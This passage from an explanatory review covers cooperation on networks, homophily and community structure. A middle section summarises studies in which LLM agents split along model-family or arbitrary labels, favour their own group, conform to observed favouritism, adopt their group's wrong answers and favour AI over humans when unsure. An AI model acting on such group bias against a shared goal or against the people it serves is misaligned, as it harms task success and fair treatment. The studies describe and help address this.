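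### Four groups with an 85% cooperation rate

In-group favouritism can be hard to detect in a population that is also segregated. Suppose a population is split into four large groups of equal size, and every agent cooperates within its own group and defects against everyone else. If agents meet at random, about 25% of meetings are cooperative. If 85% of meetings take place within groups, the cooperation rate is 85%, although no agent has changed its behaviour and cooperation between groups is still zero.

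Compare a population in which agents cooperate 85% of the time with anyone they meet.

| Population | Rate with random meetings | Rate with 85% of meetings inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only within groups | 25% | 85% |
| Cooperates 85% of the time with anyone | 85% | 85% |

An observer who sees only the overall rate in the last column cannot tell the two populations apart. The difference appears when members of different groups have to work together, such as when a company merges two teams.

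The overall rate can even fall while cooperation becomes broader. Suppose the four groups begin to mix, so that only half of all meetings are internal, and agents now cooperate in 40% of meetings with outsiders. The overall rate drops from 85% to 70%, although cooperation between groups has risen from zero to 40%. Researchers therefore have to report cooperation within and between groups separately to show whether it is broad.

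### Links and opinions that change together

The labels in these examples are fixed or inherited. Opinions can also act as labels, and people may change either their opinions or their friends to make the two match. Pham, Kondor and colleagues (2020) modelled both processes at once in *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation*. They call a society fragmented if people cooperate within many small groups but hardly at all between them, and cohesive if friendly links alone connect the groups.

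In the model, each person i has an opinion sᵢ of +1 or −1, and each link Jᵢⱼ is either friendly (+1) or hostile (−1). Links can change sign but cannot disappear. The total social stress is

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − g Σ JᵢⱼJⱼₖJₖᵢ.

The first sum covers all links and lowers stress when friends agree and enemies disagree. The second covers all triangles and represents social balance, the idea that people are comfortable when three people are all friends or when two friends share an enemy. The number g sets how much triangles matter.

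At each step, the program reverses randomly chosen opinions and then one randomly chosen link. It keeps any change that does not increase stress. It keeps a change that increases stress by ΔH with probability e^(−ΔH/T), where T, the "social temperature", measures how readily people change at random.

Under the formula, extra links can make a division harder to undo. Suppose two enemies have different opinions, with g = 1 and T = 5. If they have no acquaintances in common, becoming friends raises stress by 2, and the program accepts the change 67% of the time. If they have ten common acquaintances, each a friend of one and an enemy of the other, becoming friends would unbalance all ten triangles and raise stress by 22, so the probability falls to about 1%. People with more links tend to share more acquaintances, so their hostile links become harder to repair.

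Pham and colleagues simulated 400 people and found that, at any given temperature, society was cohesive and opinions stayed mixed below a critical number of links per person. Above that number, society split into friendly groups hostile to one another. At a temperature of 1, people with eight links each formed like-minded friendly groups of up to about 100. At a temperature of 5, such groups had no more than two or three members, but friendly links could still connect all 400 people.

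The change was abrupt, especially when people had many links, and hard to reverse. With 30 links each, a society that had become cohesive at a high temperature stayed cohesive even as the temperature fell below the point at which a fragmented society would have begun to recover. Two societies with the same number of links and the same temperature could therefore be in different states, depending on their histories. Outside pressure against hostile links, such as a religious norm, overcame the division only above a critical strength.

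Pham and colleagues argue that every society with social balance has a critical density of links. But in their own tests, the number of links hardly mattered when they reduced g, the weight on triangles, to 0.01. Nobody knows how to measure g for a real society. People in the model have only one yes-or-no opinion and gain nothing from cooperating, so the model explains how friendly relations divide but not whether people would benefit from cooperating across the divide.

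In a second model, from Pham, Alexander and colleagues (2020), *Balanced and fragmented phases in societies with homophily and social balance*, people hold opinions on several issues. Two linked people are friends if they agree on more issues than they disagree on. When people tried to balance more than a critical share of their triangles, society again fragmented abruptly. One fifth was enough for a wide range of settings. The critical share rose with the number of issues, so having more issues made fragmentation less likely.

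### When homophily protects cooperators

Other evidence suggests that homophily can help cooperation. Di Stefano and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma among people connected by several kinds of relationship at once, such as family, work and friendship. The more homophily there was, the faster the population converged on cooperation.

The condition rb > c suggests one way this can happen. Suppose that b = 3c, and that 20% of a population is red and always cooperates, while the other 80% is blue and always defects. If everyone meets at random, a red agent loses 0.4c per meeting on average and a blue agent gains 0.6c. If agents instead meet someone of their own colour 40% of the time and a random agent otherwise, a red agent gains 0.56c and a blue agent 0.36c. Homophily by colour produces an r of 0.4 here because colour predicts conduct perfectly.

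Separation can also contain a collapse, as it did for the separate groups of cooperators in Cavaliere and colleagues' simulations.

The red agents in the example help everyone they meet, whatever their colour, and they gain because they meet fewer defectors. If some blue agents began to cooperate, red agents could gain by seeking them out. But if red agents helped only their own colour, those blue agents would have no reason to keep cooperating.

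## Group labels among AI agents

In the simulations of red and blue agents, the modeller decides which strategies may depend on colour and how those strategies spread. No one sets such rules for language models, so only experiments can show how they respond to a label. This matters because many systems combine models from several companies, and an agent may learn which model each agent runs on from its prompt or from the other agents' names. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information alone can divide a group that shares a goal.

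### Two games with a shared goal

The agents ran on fairly small open-weight models from up to five families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). Groups had 9, 12 or 25 members, drawn from three, four or five families. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The votes had a different purpose in each game:

- In Leader Election, the group had to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
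- In Exclusion, agents voted to remove one another, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded once the number of agents left was no larger than the smallest family at the start.

The whole group succeeded or failed together. No agent gained anything when a leader from its own family was elected, and none lost anything by being removed.

Del Giudice and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. Without labels, agents knew one another only by names such as "agent_3". With true labels, they also saw every agent's model family, including their own. With shuffled labels, each agent's prompt gave it a false model family, which the other agents also saw. A further test replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral.

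### Measuring a split

Del Giudice and colleagues turned the votes and messages into an agreement graph. If agent A writes to agent B in five rounds, and B's next vote matches A's in four of them, the link from A to B has a weight of 0.8. They measured homophily by dividing the average weight of links between agents with the same label by the average for links between agents with different labels. A ratio of 1 means labels make no difference.

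A second measure compares the labels with communities, sets of agents that agree more with one another than with the rest. A program finds these communities without using the labels. The score is about 0 if the match is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Del Giudice and colleagues reported a split only when each of the two measures passed two statistical tests.

Both measures mix agreement with contact, because pairs that never exchange a message count as zero. Suppose agents follow half of the votes they receive, whoever sends them, but write to 80% of the agents with their own label and 40% of the others. The averages are then 0.4 within labels and 0.2 across them, a ratio of 2, even though no agent trusts its own group more. A high score shows that interaction divides along the labels, but agents may only be choosing whom to write to.

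### Groups that follow the visible label

All 24 settings with true or shuffled family labels produced a split, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table gives the range of scores for how well the communities matched the labels or, for the groups without labels, the real model families.

| Condition | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
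| Shuffled family labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

When the labels were shuffled, the communities matched the false families. In two settings they also matched the real families, but the groups there were so small and unequal that the real and false families had to overlap. The agents had little information about family besides the label. When asked which family they belonged to, the models answered correctly 35% of the time without a label, and repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one.

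Colours also produced the split, so the reputation of particular companies cannot explain it. In Exclusion, shuffled colours gave scores of 0.72 to 0.95, higher than those for family names. The split also did not depend on one family outnumbering the others, because it was just as strong when all families were the same size.

### What the split cost

The next table compares groups with true labels and groups without labels. It includes a third task, in which agents discussed difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond and elected one agent to answer for the group. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and the token count covers the agents' messages and reasoning.

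| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with labels | Extra rounds | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 42% | 76% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 46% | 82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 38% | 86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 16% | 37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 9% | 35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | Not estimated | 14% |
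| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 75% | 31% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 64% | 15% | 9% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that average success across the two games fell from 96% without labels to 81% with them, while groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. The success and round figures leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where nearly every run failed even without labels. With that case included, average success falls from 81% without labels to 67% with them.

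The voting rules help explain why a split makes it harder for a group to succeed. If nine agents in three families of three voted as family blocks, two families together would have six votes, one short of the seven needed to choose a leader. In Exclusion, two families could remove the third family one member at a time. They would then be split three against three, with four votes needed for the next removal and three more removals to go. Most groups of nine did succeed, so real agents voted less rigidly, but even a weaker tendency to vote by family would slow a group down.

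The prompts may have encouraged rivalry between families. In Leader Election, agents read that the leader would speak to humans on the group's behalf, and they had to judge who should represent the group. The GPQA-Diamond result weakens this objection, because labels still split the group when it needed a correct answer. But agents in that task also had to elect a representative.

### When giving has a cost

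Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a group label alone can have a large effect, but mainly when agents give up nothing by favouring their own group. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies, usually of eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made further, separate decisions of the same kind, some with its memory of those rounds and some without.

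The agent had to give away all ten points in the free version but could keep some for itself in the costly version. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other group, so it can range from −10 to 10.

| Model | Effect of label alone, giving is free | Effect of label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
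| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect when agents could not keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. Part of this drop occurs because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide. But in one test where agents kept about four points, the label effect was 2.6 points, well below the possible 6, so the option to keep points also changed how they divided the rest.

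History had the opposite effect. In most models, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without history and no more than 2.8 with it. With history, they therefore had more to give and more room to favour their group.

### Copying what the group does

Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones to find out what agents learned from their history. The table shows favouritism afterwards in the costly version. The last column is for an invented history in which each group had favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous to it.

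| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

On all eighteen models, agents that had seen their own group favour the other group did the same. A general increase in generosity can't explain that reversal. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, and that labels lead them to extend it to strangers. The eleven stronger OpenAI models nevertheless preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest preferred the group member.

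Conformity also explains why GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the main test, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. All agents in each society ran on the same model and started with even splits, so they never saw favouritism to copy. Astra's favouritism was 5.0 after it saw only other agents' polarized choices, and 0.2 after it saw only its own. A group of Astra agents that is fair by itself might therefore start taking sides after joining agents that already do. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity to outsiders much more readily than favouritism.

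Repairing trust within a group can strengthen favouritism too. In another experiment, two members of an agent's group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's favouritism towards its group was later 2.3 if nothing was done, 6.1 if the two apologised, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Mistreated agents in most models had been keeping 8 or 9 of their 10 points, so the gap widened because group members received more, not because outsiders received less.

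The size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording, especially for weaker models. On GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect from 3.8 to −0.1. Chen therefore makes the stronger claim about history only for the nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

### Stakes, task or model?

The two studies share no models, so their results can't show directly why labels mattered so much in Del Giudice and colleagues' games and so little in Chen's costly version. The stakes are the best-supported explanation, because Chen changed them while keeping the models and groups the same. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, voting for a candidate with one's own label carried no individual penalty, although it could make the whole group fail. That resembles Chen's free version, in which labels had a large effect on most models.

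The tasks also differ in how labels can be useful. Chen's agents made private decisions without needing anyone's agreement. In Leader Election, agents had to guess whom others would support, and no candidate was inherently correct. Visible family labels make it easier to start looking for allies, even for agents with no preference for a particular family. When true labels were visible, about 60% of messages in 12-agent Leader Election named a model family or company.

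Repetition may then enlarge a small initial bias, because an agent that sees its own family voting together in one round can conform in the next. Del Giudice and colleagues measured agreement over whole games, so their scores combine the label's initial effect with the effect of later copying. Comparing first-round votes, cast before any messages arrived, would help separate the two.

Differences between models could also explain much of the gap. The newest models in Chen's study showed almost no label effect even when giving was free, and Del Giudice and colleagues tested none of them. Running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in Leader Election would show whether they also avoid splits in coordination tasks.

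Neither study used a donation game. Agents in the two voting games gave up nothing to help a partner. In Chen's version where agents gave away their own points, the recipient gained exactly what the giver lost, so giving created no new points. Labels might matter less when refusing an outsider also wastes a gain that both sides could share.

### Whose wrong answers agents adopt

Labels can also affect which information spreads through a group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers had no group label, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

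| Type of group | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The paper's title fits model families less well than it fits AI systems in general. The discount for another family was statistically significant, but the increase for a model's own family was significant only without one unusually conformist model, Llama 3.2 3B. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that models distrusted other families than that they trusted their own.

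Suspicion helped here because the majority was always wrong, but it does harm when the other group is right. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents with assigned personas received conflicting answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer.

A correction from outside the group can make models more likely to adopt their group's error. When Soffer and colleagues added one peer from the other group who gave the correct answer, models adopted their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without that peer, averaged over the three types of group. In a system with models from several companies, one correct agent may therefore do little to stop an error that another company's agents share.

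Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. They adopted the wrong answer only 6.7% of the time with unlabelled peers, and the group made no significant difference on average. But reasoning may not prevent splits in voting. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents reasoned before they voted, and some used it to plan alliances along family lines.

### Humans as the other group

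Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether agents would favour other AI agents over people. They divided 64 participants into two groups and had agents choose among 13 ways to allocate points. Options near one end gave more points to a member of the agent's own group and fewer to a member of the other.

When both groups were made up of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, this bias disappeared and choices moved back to the middle. This is consistent with Soffer and colleagues' results, in which models did not significantly discount answers from human majorities.

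Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a norm of treating humans well, which applies only when they recognise a human. They report that bias can return when agents are unsure whether they are dealing with a person. Soffer and colleagues say another possible reason for their own result is that models already assume unlabelled participants are human, so adding the label changes little.

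In Wang and colleagues' task, the agent making the allocation also gave up nothing of its own. Chen's results suggest that such tasks reveal little about what agents do when they have something to lose. An agent that divides points fairly between a human and another agent might behave differently if helping the human made its own task harder.

### Links that language models choose

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the groups. Homophily could also create groups if agents choose their own links. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025), agents joined a growing network one at a time. Each newcomer saw how many links each of 50 members had, along with one attribute of each member, such as age or political orientation, and chose three members to link to.

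All four models tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, tended to choose members who shared the newcomer's attribute. Political orientation had the strongest effect, while gender and education had the weakest. With GPT-4o Mini, networks separated almost completely along nearly every attribute. When the list showed only how many links each member had, the models chose the best-connected members, which concentrates links even more than ordinary preferential attachment does.

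These choices may reflect the limited information the agents were given more than the models' own tendencies, since a newcomer that knows only one attribute and a number has little else to base a decision on. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents interacted freely, what they expressed in the moment, starting with their opening exchange, predicted which pairs lasted, while similar traits did not.

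An agent with a conscientious personality might also choose a conscientious partner because that partner suits the task, rather than because the two are similar. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) controls for this by first recording which partners an agent with no assigned personality picks for the same tasks. It counts only a preference beyond that baseline as homophily.

Chirper.ai is a much larger network, a social media site where all the users are LLM agents. People write a short description of each agent, which then posts and follows others by itself. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow others whose posts resembled theirs. Once connected, they also grew more alike, with the similarity between neighbours rising about sixfold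 in a year.

Selection (linking to similar agents) and influence (becoming more like the accounts one follows) seem to have mattered at different times. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) gave each Chirper.ai agent a weekly score for how masculine or feminine its language was. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new link by 17.5%. Between weeks 17 and 32, agents were slightly more likely to follow those whose scores differed from their own. From weeks 33 to 48, agents' language shifted towards that of the accounts they followed.

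The site's keyword search may have contributed to the sorting, since an agent searching for posts about cats would come across other cat enthusiasts without preferring them to anyone else. The data are also old by the standards of language models. Following an account requires no sacrifice and doesn't necessarily help its owner, so Chirper.ai, like Moltbook, provides evidence about who connects with whom but not about who cooperates.

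### Hiding labels but keeping records

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents should see only the information they need about one another's abilities. The program that assigns the work would still have a record of which company and model each agent came from, so people could trace faults. Their results support this for the models they tested, since no group without labels split. But if arbitrary colours can divide a group, shared ability tags such as "coder" and "reviewer" might do the same.

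Hiding an agent's group label has a different effect from hiding its identity, because agents need to recognise individuals to choose partners. The table shows what agents can do with each kind of information.

| What agents see | Can they favour a group? | Can they avoid a known defector? |
|---|---|---|
| Names and group labels | Yes | Yes |
| Names only | Only if they have learned who belongs to which group | Yes |
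| Group labels only | Yes | Only by avoiding the whole group |
| Neither | No | No |

Del Giudice and colleagues' groups without labels belong in the second row. The agents in these groups kept the same names throughout a game, so they could remember how each of the others had behaved. They never learned who belonged to which family, and no split appeared.

Removing labels after agents have seen them may not work. Chen hid the labels after ten rounds, but agents still favoured their own group because they recognised its members by name. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. An operator who wants to prevent a split should therefore hide the labels before agents first meet.

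Giving agents new names would also erase useful records of how each one had behaved. The stronger models in Chen's experiments could reward a generous outsider only because they knew which agent had been generous. Constantly changing names could lead agents to treat everyone as a newcomer. In another of Chen's tests, agents running on most models gave an established member of their group about 9 of 10 points and a newcomer about 1.

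Instructions can reduce bias without hiding anything. Of the three remedies Lei and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, the most effective was telling agents to ignore identity and judge arguments on their merits. Early experience could also help. In Chen's study, agents that had seen everyone split points evenly showed little or no favouritism. Both approaches leave individual records intact, but neither has been tested in the voting games where labels did the most damage.

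Replacing group labels with labels that mark agents as trustworthy is riskier. When Soffer and colleagues described the peers as safety-aligned, models adopted the peers' wrong answer 19.6% of the time, up from 13.3%. Anyone able to fake such a label could use it to spread errors. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' and having an outside party verify identities. Verification would also make it harder for a rejected agent to return under a new name, if the party issuing names can recognize it.

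## Communities and the bridges between them

Agents that never see a group label can still form groups if most of them keep dealing with the same small circle. Network scientists call such a circle a community, meaning a set of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. A bridge is a link between two communities.

### Divided networks that stay connected

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, in *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, use the standard measure of how strongly a network divides, called modularity. It compares the share of links that run inside communities with the share expected if the links were placed at random and every node kept its degree:

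Q = Σ(eᵣ − aᵣ²),

where eᵣ is the share of all links that lie inside community r, and aᵣ is that community's share of all link-ends. In the earlier example of two groups of 50 agents, each with nine links inside its group and one outside, each group contains 45% of the links and half of the link-ends, so Q is 2(0.45 − 0.25), or 0.4.

A network can be divided into communities without being fragmented. Two fully linked groups of 50 agents with no links between them have a modularity of 0.5. Adding one bridge lowers the modularity only to 0.4996, but every agent can now reach every other, and a strategy that starts in one group can take over both.

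### Why joining two stars helps

Under the death-birth rule, selection can favour cooperation on two stars joined at their hubs, but never on a single star. This follows from the condition for selection to favour cooperation, b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, where the coalescence times t₁, t₂ and t₃ measure how long two agents have different strategies. The table gives these times for very large stars whose hubs are all linked to one another.

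| Number of stars | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 29 | 48 | 1.61 |

On a single star, a cooperator and its rival two steps away receive help for the same length of time. Joining two stars with a bridge changes this because agents in different stars can have different strategies for a very long time. The cooperator's helper is one step from the cooperator, while the rival's helper is three steps from the cooperator. A three-step walk has more chances to cross the bridge, so the rival's helper is more likely to be in the other star, where cooperation may not have arrived. The cooperator therefore receives help for longer than its rival.

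For m large stars, Allen and colleagues give a threshold of (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). The bridge's attachment points matter less than the number of stars. With two stars, the threshold is 3 if the bridge connects an outer agent of one to the hub of the other. If it connects two outer agents, a figure in the paper gives 3, but the derivation gives 2.8.

In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) obtain the same 2.8 from a general formula for stars joined by a chain of intermediaries. They also show that the threshold is lower when the stars are similar in size. If one has ten times as many outer agents as the other, the threshold for joined hubs rises from 2.5 to about 4.5.

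### Dense groups with weak links between them

A fully linked group is shaped like the opposite of a star, but it also suppresses cooperation. Allen and colleagues studied a population divided into such groups, which they call islands. Links within an island have a strength of 1, and links between islands are weaker. The table shows the thresholds for 100 agents divided equally among islands when the links between islands are extremely weak.

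| Islands | Agents on each | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 4 | 25 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3 |

Any 100-agent network has exactly these thresholds if its links are equally strong and each agent has as many of them as an island agent has within its own island. Ten islands of ten, for example, do no better than a random network in which every agent has nine neighbours. In this model, the division helps because each agent interacts with only a small part of the population. Nowak, who worked on both studies, explains this similarly in the Harvard Gazette's *Correcting a lack of cooperation*, saying that when two dense clusters join, "the whole structure is no longer dense".

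Stronger links between islands undo the advantage. With ten islands of ten agents each, the threshold is about 13.6 when 9% of each agent's interaction is with other islands, and about 93 when half of it is. When two thirds of the interaction is with other islands, no benefit is large enough to support cooperation.

Cooperation also does worse when islands are unequal in size. With two islands and very weak links, a split of 55 and 45 agents is enough to rule it out. Allen and colleagues confirmed in several small cases that equal islands with very weak links are best for cooperation, and they conjecture that this holds for any number of islands. These results all assume death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, defection wins even on equal islands.

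### Gates and brokers

Fotouhi and colleagues modeled dense groups connected through specific agents instead of through weak links between everyone. A gate is a group member with a link outside the group, and a broker is an agent between groups. The next table applies their formulas for large groups to groups of 50, so the thresholds are approximate.

| Connection | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| Two groups, gates linked directly | 2,500 |
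| Two groups, one broker between the gates | 1,000 |
| Two groups, two brokers in a chain | 200 |
| Four groups around one broker | 100 |

The second broker makes such a difference because of the strong-tie effect described earlier. A single broker's two partners each have about 50 links, so they seldom choose the broker in return. In a chain of two, each broker is one of the other's only two partners, so it gets back much of the help it gives.

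Even a threshold of 100 is too high for most real situations, and Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that their connections may not be enough for very large groups. Cooperation could also spread extremely slowly. With two groups of 50 and one direct link, agents on opposite sides would each have to update more than 1,200 times, on average, before their strategies could be traced to a common source. In the meantime, one group could be fully cooperative and the other fully defecting, so cooperation would be fragmented even though the network is connected.

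### Communities in real friendship networks

Fotouhi and colleagues also used a program to divide friendship networks from earlier studies into communities. They calculated the threshold for each community on its own and for each whole network.

| Network | People | Each community alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade pupils | 24 | None; none | 41 |
| Fifth-grade pupils | 22 | None; none | 19 |
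| High school, two communities | 37 | 10; 18 | 7.9 |
| High school, three communities | 37 | 10; none; none | 7.9 |
| Karate club | 34 | 14.5; 11.5 | 7.5 |

Each whole network is better for cooperation than its parts, but only the two primary-school networks consist entirely of parts that suppress cooperation on their own. In the karate club, both communities allow cooperation on their own.

The comparison also changes the size of the population, which matters a lot in groups this small. If 12 people have six friends each, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If 24 people have six friends each, the threshold is 11, whether or not the network has communities. To isolate the effect of communities, researchers would have to compare networks that have the same number of people and links but are divided differently.

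Another of the team's papers, *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (2018), comes close to such a test. A stochastic block model links two agents with one probability if they belong to the same community and with another if they don't. In the paper's main example, its approximate formula for the threshold was accurate to within 1% for networks of 40 or more agents. The formula uses only the population size and the average and spread of the agents' numbers of links, so community membership affects its estimate only through how many links each agent has.

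The paper considers 100 agents split into dense communities, where 80% of possible internal links exist. It gives a threshold of about 200 for two sparsely joined communities and 33 for four. Selection can no longer favour cooperation once the share of possible links between communities that exist exceeds about 20% with two communities, or 40% with four. At these points the average agent is linked to half the population, which is also the limit on networks where every agent has the same number of links.

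### How many links between groups?

These thresholds favour sparse connections, but some simulations find that connections can also be too sparse. *Spreading of cooperative behaviour across interdependent groups* (Jiang and Perc, 2013) starts with two separate groups. Each agent in group B, with some probability, replaces one of its internal links with a link to a random agent in group A. No agent can have more than one link to the other group. The game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, as in the Spanish experiment.

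Cooperation was highest when an intermediate share of group B's agents switched. Jiang and Perc explain that cooperative behaviour cannot pass between the groups when there are too few links, and that the groups act as one when there are too many. Links between groups were also more likely than links within them to connect two cooperators.

The results for each group also suggest that part of the benefit came from group B having fewer internal links. The rise and fall in cooperation occurred mainly in group B, which was losing those links. In group A, which only gained links, cooperation rose steadily or hardly changed. Some of the benefit might therefore have appeared if group B's internal links had simply been removed.

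The effect also depended on the groups' internal structure and on the temptation to defect. It was negligible when group A was scale-free, because cooperation was already high there. When both groups were regular networks, connections mostly harmed cooperation if a defector earned less than 1.15 times the payoff for mutual cooperation, and an optimum appeared only above that level. Connections helped most where the groups had trouble sustaining cooperation separately.

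*Probabilistic interconnection between interdependent networks promotes cooperation in the public goods game* (2012) also reports that cooperation was highest at an intermediate level of connection. But in *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks*, Chen, Fu and Wang found that fewer links between communities could promote cooperation when the total number of links stayed the same.

Lozano and colleagues compared two real networks under a different rule, in which agents copied the neighbour with the highest total payoff. One network linked people who exchanged email at a Spanish university, and the other linked users of an encryption program who had vouched for each other's keys. As the temptation to defect rose, cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 15% on the email network, but varied by no more than about 10% on the encryption network over almost the whole range of temptation.

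The email network's communities had many links between them and no dominant members. The encryption network's communities had few links between them and often contained a local hub that most members copied. Lozano and colleagues built artificial networks with each combination of features and found the same contrast. On the artificial version of the encryption network, however, cooperation stayed close to its starting share, because the structure protected existing cooperation from the temptation to defect but did little to spread it.

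### Cooperation that stops at the group boundary

In all these models, an agent treats every neighbour the same way, so a cooperator next to a bridge automatically helps an outsider. *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023) lets agents choose between helping only their own group and helping everyone.

The basic model has two groups of four agents. Each agent has one unit, which it can keep or put into one of two pools. The group pool doubles the unit and divides it among the group's four members, who get 0.5 each. The public pool triples it and divides it among all eight agents, who get 0.375 each. A public contribution creates more value overall, but the contributor's group gets only 1.5 from it, compared with 2 from a contribution to the group pool.

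Each agent then meets another and can give up one unit to help it. Universal cooperators contribute to the public pool and help other universal cooperators from either group. Parochial cooperators contribute to their group's pool and help only other parochial cooperators in their own group. Free-riders neither contribute nor help. Agents can copy successful strategies from anyone in the population, not only from neighbours.

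Gross and colleagues varied how much help was worth to the recipient and how often agents met members of the other group. The table shows which strategy dominated.

| Value of help | All meetings inside the group | Half of meetings with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Parochial cooperation | Free-riding |
| 7 | Parochial cooperation | Universal cooperation |

When help is worth 7, each agent gains 6 per round from giving and receiving it. Universal cooperators can exchange help with agents from both groups. If half of all meetings are with outsiders, parochial cooperators can exchange help in only half their meetings and gain at most 3 per round on average.

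When help is worth 2.5, a parochial cooperator whose meetings are all inside its group gains 1.5, which is more than the one unit it contributes. If half its meetings are with outsiders, the gain falls to 0.75, which is less than that unit. Universal cooperators could still gain 1.5, but they do better than free-riders only if they make up more than two thirds of the whole population, which is hard to reach from a small start.

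Gross and colleagues tested the model with 336 people in 42 sessions of eight. Each session lasted 20 rounds, and help was worth 3. Participants saw what their partner had contributed before deciding whether to help.

| Choice | Partners only from own group | Partners from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the public pool | 52% | 73% |
| Contributed to the group's pool | 37% | 20% |

Contact between groups changed whom people cooperated with and how they rewarded one another, but had no detectable effect on free-riding. People who met only members of their own group helped universal and parochial cooperators about equally often, while those who also met outsiders helped universal cooperators more. Contact was not strictly necessary for universal cooperation, since about half of the choices were universal without it, far more than the model predicted.

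In further simulations, Gross and colleagues divided 128 agents into 2 to 32 groups. Universal cooperation became rarer as the number of groups rose. But populations with many small groups could sustain parochial cooperation even when help was worth relatively little.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examine different outcomes. Fotouhi and colleagues ask whether cooperation can take over, and Jiang and Perc measure how common it is. Neither model includes agents that cooperate only with their own group, so neither can show cooperation stopping at the group boundary. Gross and colleagues measure whether cooperation reaches outsiders. In their experiment, roughly nine in ten choices were cooperative whether or not the groups had contact, and contact mainly changed who benefited.

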